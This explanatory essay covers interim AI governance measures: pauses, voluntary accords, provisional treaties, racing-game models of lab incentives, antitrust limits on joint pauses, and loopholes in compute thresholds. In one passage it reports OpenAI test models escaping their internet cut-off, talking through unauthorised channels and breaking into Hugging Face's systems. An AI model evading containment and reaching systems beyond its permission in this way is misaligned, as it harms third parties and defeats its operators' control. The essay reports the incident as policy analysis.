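# How Interim AI Governance Measures Change Incentives Before a Final Regime Is in Place

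## What interim measures are and how they act on incentives

In AI governance, an interim measure is a rule, pledge or agreement that its makers mean to keep only until a lasting arrangement, called the target regime, replaces it. The transition path is the sequence of measures leading to that regime, with their dates and conditions. Most current proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These proposals usually cover capability research, the work that makes models more capable, but not safety research or ordinary customer service.

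Lasting rules take years to negotiate, but frontier models change within months, so governments and companies adopt interim measures that can be put in place sooner. These measures also change incentives. A company that expects a limit will behave differently before it takes effect, and a government that has signed a weak agreement will have different options in the next negotiation than if it had signed nothing. Such changes can make the final regime easier or impossible to achieve, so a measure's value depends on them as well as on the risk it removes while in force.

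### The main kinds

A voluntary accord is the quickest interim measure to arrange because it doesn't require legislation. President Trump and executives of six AI and chip companies signed one at the White House on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord includes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

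A temporary pause is more demanding for the companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, begins with a pause in which the US government would order frontier developers to stop improving their models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to require developers to use all their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) to serve customers. The group describes the pause as a stopgap. It prefers a legal cap on the risk each company may run, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The cap would take longer to prepare, so the proposal includes two intermediate options to use until it is ready. Here the pause is the interim measure, the risk cap is the target regime, and the order of the options is the transition path.

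Some laws have their own interim stage because their parts take effect on different dates. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of its other provisions would start only after 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The AI Futures Project's worked example assumes that the whole takeoff, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, would also last 18 months at full speed. If that assumption held and the takeoff began as the law passed, the emergency power would be most of the law in force until the takeoff ended.

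States can also sign a provisional agreement and promise to negotiate a permanent one. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the countries behind Intelsat, an international satellite communications organisation, did this in the 1960s. The interim agreements were reached quickly and favoured the United States, which held 60.1 percent of the votes, although important decisions needed a supermajority. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks on the definitive agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973. Forethought has also recommended "explicitly interim governance arrangements" for any coalition of democracies that builds artificial general intelligence. A provisional agreement can end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the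 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international halt to dangerous capability advances that would last until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk.

### Three channels

An interim measure acts on incentives by changing current rewards, people's expectations, and their power over the final terms. Suppose a developer called Alder is six months ahead of its nearest competitor, Birch, and uses half its chips for capability research. In January the government announces that for one year, starting in July, no company may train a model above a certain size.

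From July on, the chips Alder had set aside for its next large model still cost money every day. Alder can use them to serve more customers, run safety experiments, or do capability work that the limit doesn't restrict, such as many small training runs or finding better ways to use its existing models. The most profitable use depends on how the government has worded the limit, so the same twelve months could produce more revenue, more safety research, or nearly as much capability research as before.

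Alder's incentives also depend on whether it expects the limit to be extended. During the year, it has to decide whether to reserve a data centre for the month when the limit is due to end. Suppose the reservation costs $1 billion and brings in $3 billion if the limit ends on time, but nothing if the government extends it. If p is the chance of an extension, reserving is profitable when (1 − p) × 3 > 1, or when p is below two-thirds. If Alder's managers put the chance at 50 percent, they reserve the site and start training as soon as the limit ends. If they put it at 80 percent, they keep the money or spend it on the kind of testing that a permanent law would require, even though the text of the limit is the same. A limit strict enough to stop all large training in July, but certain to lapse a year later, would therefore reward both restraint while it applies and preparation to train rapidly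 once it ends.

Even mild measures create expectations of this sort. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to design a voluntary framework for dealing with frontier developers before they release models widely. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. A company that takes this seriously will start preparing for that oversight before the rules are written.

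By the following summer, Alder and Birch both want a say in the permanent law. If the limit bound both companies and both obeyed, Alder still leads by roughly six months. If it bound only Alder, Birch has had twelve months to close a six-month gap and, at an unchanged pace, is now about six months ahead. Alder, which might have accepted a strict permanent rule a year earlier, then wants room to catch up. Officials may also have gained some power. If the limit came with inspections, they have spent a year reading Alder's records and depend less on Alder's account of what is feasible.

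States can use this third channel on purpose. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The plan relies on a guess about how Beijing would interpret the pause. Beijing would have a reason to negotiate if it saw the pause as a sign of good faith, but if it saw a chance to catch up, it would have a reason to prolong the talks as long as possible.

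### Who gains and who loses by delay

The result of slowing down, for a frontier developer, depends almost entirely on whether its competitors slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explains that a lab that speeds up improves its own chance of commercial leadership, while every lab shares the added danger of a catastrophe. A lab that slows down alone gives up the whole private gain and gets only its own share of the safety benefit.

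The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has a commercial stake in how any slowdown works. In Gan's model, slower development also means that developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but the world is exposed to systems at that level for longer. If developers learned nothing about safety during the delay, it would only increase exposure.

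Smaller firms may gain from a limit on the largest training runs, which gives them time to catch up, but they are less likely to help draft the terms. In early August 2026, a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies produced a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. A firm that cannot read the rules has trouble preparing for them.

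Investors have paid for chips and data centres in advance, and delay pushes back the return. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market and a third of the country's wealth depended on the AI story. Even so, investors do not necessarily punish every slowdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That was one morning's trading in one stock after a bad week, so it is weak evidence of how markets would react to a legally binding year-long limit.

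Governments gain time to learn how to test models and to hire people who can do it. They risk losing economic growth, new medicines and, if other countries carry on, a strategic lead. But IFP, a think tank in Washington, warns that if serious harm comes before officials have prepared, public pressure could push them into badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

Rival states gain most when the leader slows down alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models what happens when domestic companies jointly adopt the research pace they would choose if no foreign rival existed. At that pace, a foreign rival overtakes them after about 13.6 months. The AI Futures Project expects the leader to lose less of its lead, because Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models and could also steal models and algorithms, so an American slowdown would leave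 them less to copy. How much a rival gains therefore depends on how much of its progress is its own, which outside observers can only estimate.

### How the question became urgent in 2026

Proposals to pause AI development go back to at least 2023. In 2026, AI was beginning to take over the work of building better AI, and the companies using it for this started to ask for a way to slow development.

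On April 7 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The executive order followed on June 2. Two days later, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It said Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. IFP later reviewed the evidence on automated AI research and found strong signs of progress in the skills it requires. The length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. In August it was less clear whether this progress had already made AI improve faster overall. Anthropic's own tests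 showed a steeper trend, but tests by the research group Epoch AI did not. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

In July, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software and had supposedly cut them off from the internet, but they got around the restriction and communicated with one another through unauthorised channels. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached Hugging Face's servers on July 11, an alert led OpenAI to investigate on July 19, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem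 in early July.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible, and delayed some of its frontier training runs. The damage was small, but the incident exposed a gap in the measures then under discussion. The June order dealt with contact between companies and government before a wide release, and OpenAI had never planned to release this model, so a rule that takes effect at release would have applied too late or not at all.

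A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a request for help in building the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to do it together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and governmental tools for automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google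 DeepMind's, according to a count cited in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on the blog thezvi.

The letter did not set a threshold for when pacing should begin or name anyone to decide when it had been crossed. "Pacing" can also mean very different policies. IFP takes it to mean identifying the most dangerous kinds of automated research and, once they pass a set threshold, moving people and compute into products or safety work. Under that policy, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The AI Futures Project takes it to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level are created, and its first option would temporarily stop all frontier progress. A signatory could have had either in mind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from advanced AI, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" did not distinguish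 present-day security problems from the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it, arguing that fewer people would have signed a more precise text. That is probably right, but it also means the signatures are much better evidence of support for having the option than of how signatories would want to use it.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Formal models let a researcher change one rule and hold everything else fixed. In Gan's model, three competing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while the same labs under one shared limit take 69 months. These figures come from assumed inputs, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example, then set the strength of competition so that the labs would put half their compute into research. Even the direction of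 the result depends on assuming that a month of delay prevents more danger when the labs are moving faster, which is true for Gan's main inputs but not for some others. Such a model is useful for finding which assumptions a policy depends on, but it is poor at predicting dates.

Historical cases involve real governments bargaining over real money. Intelsat completed the move from interim agreements to definitive ones, and Forethought can trace what happened afterwards, up to Intelsat's privatisation in 2001. But communications satellites differ from advanced AI systems, which might escape their operators or help design their successors. There is also no way to test whether a permanent treaty would have come sooner without the interim stage.

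Direct evidence about measures aimed at automated AI research goes back only to the summer of 2026 and consists mostly of announcements: the July letter, OpenAI's delayed training runs, the September accord, and bills that Congress has not passed. Outsiders can date these exactly, but it is much harder for them to find out whether any company's capability research has slowed as a result, because the companies hold most of the records that would show this.

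## Deciding who must be bound

A limit on capability research can cover one company that imposes it on itself, a group of companies that volunteer, or every frontier developer. A rule that covers every developer takes longest to arrange, which is a reason to begin with those that are willing. How much less a partial limit achieves depends on how the other developers respond.

### A company that goes first

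In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." In November the company did take some unilateral steps, which Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On a trial basis, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. No incident prompted this delay, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough by then. Constantin (2026)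 reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. More than 100 staff, including several senior leaders of capability research, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work.

Only some of these measures slow capability research. A paused release keeps a model from customers, but Anthropic's researchers can still use it, and during the 14-day wait they can keep using the previous model. The delay to pretraining and the transfer of senior researchers probably slow research more. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said they rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest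 AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement.

Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between that and Anthropic's own 14 days to pressure from competitors and investors. If that is right, the difference is a rough measure of how much longer a willing company would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

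Amodei also expects voluntary steps to spread. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company changes its competitors' behaviour by example. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and good practices help it recruit. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a company has more influence when it leads but also speeds up the whole field by leading.

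The argument is most convincing for practices that are easy to copy. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's), and later that month the White House accord recommended similar steps to the industry. A slower pace is harder to spread this way, because a rival that doesn't slow down gains ground. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extinction risks from technology, asked all labs to pause training runs for six months (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

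### A model of the race

The racing model that Gan published in November 2026 can be used to quantify the difference between one company holding back and every company doing so. In the model, a lab running at full speed gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab decides.

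Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

where K is the lab's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research. Productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models are better at research. The square root means that a lab needs four times the compute to double its pace. At full speed it takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish.

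From this Gan derives T, the number of months until a lab reaches F = 1:

exp(gT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^0.5 × (exp(18g) − 1)

Here x₀ is the full-speed research share of 50 percent, and g is ln 2/12, or about 0.058 per month. Suppose a lab halves its research share to 25 percent. Then exp(18g) is 2.83, the square root of x₀/x is 1.41, and the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59. Taking the logarithm and dividing by g gives T = 22.1 months. Despite the cut, the lab arrives only about four months later, because its compute kept growing. To arrive at 69 months, it has to cut the share to 0.06 percent, about one chip in 1,700.

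Safety knowledge, S, accumulates at 0.086 units a month when a lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety. It reduces the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

The state hazard, h(F), is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. The step hazard, k(F) × dF/dt, is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and it disappears when capability stops growing. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts both hazards to about 36 percent of what they would otherwise be.

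The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the takeoff period, and the probability of a catastrophe is P = 1 − exp(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, for example, gives H = 0.12 and P = 11 percent. Gan sets H at 1.39 for full-speed development, which corresponds to the 75 percent probability in the AI Futures Project's example. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, so at full speed most of the danger comes in the last three months.

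Labs hurry because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. The prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all of them. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Among three otherwise level labs, that raises the leader's chance of winning from one in three to 55 percent.

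Suppose a lab is deciding whether to delay by one more month, and let V be the cumulative hazard that the month would remove if every lab waited. A lab that waits alone removes only V/3. It also loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. So it waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means V must be at least 8.25 percent. Under a common rule, the labs remove all of V and their relative positions stay the same, so waiting is worthwhile whenever V is above 0.25 percent. In general, a racing lab waits only if V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ is the contest sensitivity and π is the prize as a fraction of the industry's value.

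This 33-fold difference separates an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a 69-month takeoff with a chance of about 6 percent. The common rule here maximises the labs' joint payoff, so it leaves out what customers lose when better models come years later. If the labs may delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule allows 7.7 percent of compute for research, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

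A common rule on safety effort reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if it doesn't also limit speed. In Gan's model, when every lab must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the labs raise research to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent when a common limit on research is added. The September accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in this model it would not slow the race.

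### One lab's restraint against everyone's

Gan also works out what happens when one of the three labs limits its research and the other two respond in their own best interest. All three start at a research share of 50 percent and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Limit on research share | Share the two rivals choose | Catastrophe probability if one lab keeps the limit | Catastrophe probability if all three keep it | Part of the common rule's gain that one lab achieves |
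|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Industry hazard in the model is the average over the three labs, so a lab that almost stops removes nearly a third of it. If its rivals carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 61 percent. But its rivals also slow down somewhat because they have one fewer competitor to beat, which lowers the chance to 57 percent. The restrained lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 100.

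The same formulas give a rough estimate of the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay, assuming that it postpones the end of the takeoff by the full six weeks and that rivals do not react. If one of three labs delayed alone, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent, and that lab's chance of the prize would fall from 33 to 31 percent. If all three labs delayed by six weeks, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 72 percent and each lab's chance of the prize would stay the same.

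The statistician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and that no progress happens during the waiting periods. Six 14-day waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. He objects even more to Anthropic's condition that it will adopt longer waits only if its competitors do. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He sides with those who want the labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

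Gan's table gives this position some support. A lab that nearly stops removes 18 percentage points of risk on its own, far more than a short wait could. But the model omits two effects that matter to the dispute. A leading company that stopped and explained why might change what governments and rivals do, which Häggström's side is counting on. It might also leave the lead to a less careful competitor. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation now missing. Gan's labs are all equally careful, so the danger is the same whichever one leads. Whether a company should stop alone depends largely on how much more careful it is than the competitor that would take the lead, and the company is badly placed to judge that.

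### How far the figures depend on the inputs

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would race, so the model cannot show that real labs do. If the contest were half as decisive, the three labs would spend 8 percent of their compute on research, finish in 29 months and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as decisive, they would spend the maximum of 95 percent, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance.

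The level of danger matters as much. Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure he takes from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's full-speed figure, but they show how far opinions differ. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 percent, the labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize, because they prefer to be paid sooner and each counts only a third of the danger it adds. Weakening the contest would therefore do little to slow them.

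If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest in the model makes a 50 percent research share the labs' best choice. With the contest at its original strength, the labs choose the maximum share of 95 percent in a takeoff of nine or 12 months, and 33 percent in a slow takeoff of 36 months. The common rule still makes development much slower and safer in all these cases, with risks between about 4 and 10 percent. This conclusion assumes that safety research works. If it did not, neither racing labs nor a common rule would delay development.

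So the ranking of the three options is more reliable than the size of the differences between them. But the ranking could be affected by a simplification in Gan's model, where each lab chooses its research share once and can't change it. Labs therefore can't slow down on the condition that others do, or punish a rival that speeds up.

### Whether rivals can restrain one another

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that have signed no agreement and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

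Restraint is still possible. A leader close to the threshold can slow down or stop until the other firm catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety does. Whether they do this depends on the risk. If the risk is low, restraint never lasts, because either firm gains by racing. If it is high, a firm prefers to slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last if both firms expect it. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down first. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to make it race, although both firms would be better off if both held back.

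An interim measure might be useful in this middle range, although Fudenberg and Koh do not study temporary rules. If firms race mainly because each expects the other to, a common rule could hold both back long enough for their expectations to change, and some of the restraint might last after the rule ended. At low risk, they would race again once the rule ended.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and each firm's newest models stay hidden for six months. If one firm secretly moves at full speed while its rival moves only as fast as safety, the first firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. In the middle range of risk, the firms can trust each other only if the delay is short enough, and otherwise they race. Embedded evaluators who report on internal models would shorten the delay and so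 make mutual restraint possible, but the firms could still race however short the delay is.

In Gan's model, publishing research has a stronger effect than reporting on it. If every lab released its capability findings at once, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab would have no private reason to hurry and would fully weigh its own contribution to the danger, so all would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. Even a delay of a few months would restore some of the competition.

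All of this is harder with more companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect to lose from reaching artificial general intelligence. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. This also explains why a chief executive might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

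Gan finds a similar effect when the number of labs increases. Two labs would put 11 percent of their compute into research, three would put in 50 percent, and four would put in 95 percent, the maximum. A common rule that exempts smaller developers could therefore lose much of its effect if one of them grows into a serious competitor. Another option is to reduce the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can make the race safer in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project. They also find that when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the danger, because the firms put part of the extra into safety. In that case, limiting everyone's compute could increase the danger.

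The two models differ on whether rivals will follow a firm that slows down. According to UChicago News, a credible promise by one firm to slow down should lead its competitors to do the same. Gan finds that, for small changes in speed, this depends on the size of the prize. Rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times that amount with three labs and more than 15 times with five. In Gan's main example, there are three labs and the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small change in one lab's speed does not affect the others' speed. A voluntary measure is therefore more promising when two companies are far ahead of the rest than when five are close together.

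### When regulating the race does harm

Binding everyone can also make things worse if the danger is small and the benefits of speed are large. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population of developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy does best. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and work at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose all their gains.

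When the race is short and the final prize dominates, safe development gives the population a higher average payoff if p is greater than 1 − 1/s, but developers choose it on their own only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger is enough to make developers careful, so regulation changes nothing. Between the thresholds, regulation helps because everyone would gain from safety but most developers skip precautions. Han and colleagues find that below 0.33, forcing developers to be safe lowers average welfare by delaying the benefits.

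Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern, with firms racing at low risk and holding back at high risk. Han's lower threshold is a poor guide for AI policy, though, because welfare in that model is the average payoff of the developers. In a disaster they lose their winnings, and nobody outside the race loses anything. The paper's results hold when the competitors share the damage, but a catastrophe that killed or impoverished the public would justify a common rule at a much lower probability than one in three. Fudenberg and Koh's firms likewise count only their own lost profits. The warning that a strict rule has a real downside if the danger turns out to be small still applies.

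### The legal obstacle to a joint pause

An agreement among companies is the obvious interim measure if one company's restraint achieves too little and a law takes too long. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output, whatever their reasons. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

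The legal risk depends on the scheme's design. Felstead's example is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They all resume when they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. If they sign a contract to pause, a court might find it automatically illegal. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

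The companies also could not be sure that a court would accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not. These risks could deter a company from joining a pause even if a court would eventually have allowed it.

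The September accord carries less antitrust risk because it covers safety controls and does not limit each company's speed, although Gan notes that its regular meetings to set standards may still raise concerns. The kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe probably also carries less risk, because each firm slows down in response to what it sees its rival doing and neither promises anything. Independent evaluators who publish their findings could make this restraint easier, provided that the companies do not agree on how each will respond.

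Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that it should explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. Even with that guidance, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. A statute requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would remove most of the problem, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and, as of June, the least likely in the near term.

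## Choosing what to restrict

Even a law that binds every frontier developer has to restrict something inspectors can measure, such as the size of a training run, the share of chips a company uses for research, or the age of the models that help with it. These are only proxies for the danger, so a company can often stay within the limit by substitution, doing much the same work in another form. The same thing happened in arms control after the SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers, and both countries fitted more warheads to each missile.

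### Training-compute thresholds in existing laws

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both thresholds gave developers a reason to stay below them, although neither capped training compute.

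*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a developer can get a more capable model while staying under a compute threshold. The developer can train a model to just under the threshold and then improve it by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected data. It can use a strong existing model to train a new one, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. It can enlarge an existing model instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. Or it can use more compute after training, when the model is answering questions (inference).

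Extra inference can save the most training compute. With 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute, a developer can usually reach the same capability with about a hundredth of the training compute. A capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training would then take 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold. That much inference would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but a company might pay for it when the model is working on the company's own research. The saving is limited because many of these techniques eventually stop benefiting from more compute, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU threshold, the revoked US threshold and the UK's voluntary code all leave out inference.

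Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has kept a model small to escape a law. Epoch AI places Llama-3 70B and Yi Lightning just under 10^25 FLOP, but those estimates don't show why their developers stopped there. The best-documented move away from training compute had commercial causes. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor because new methods of training after the pretraining stage gave better returns and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. These methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $2 million on them makes a $20 million pretraining run as good as a $200 million one. Epoch AI doesn't list regulation among the reasons for the change, but a compute threshold set between the two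 models would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, which was better at many tasks.

The EU has ways to correct such errors. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it about the model. Developers can also submit evidence that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than its status as a presumption suggests, because it gives officials with few resources a clear cutoff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

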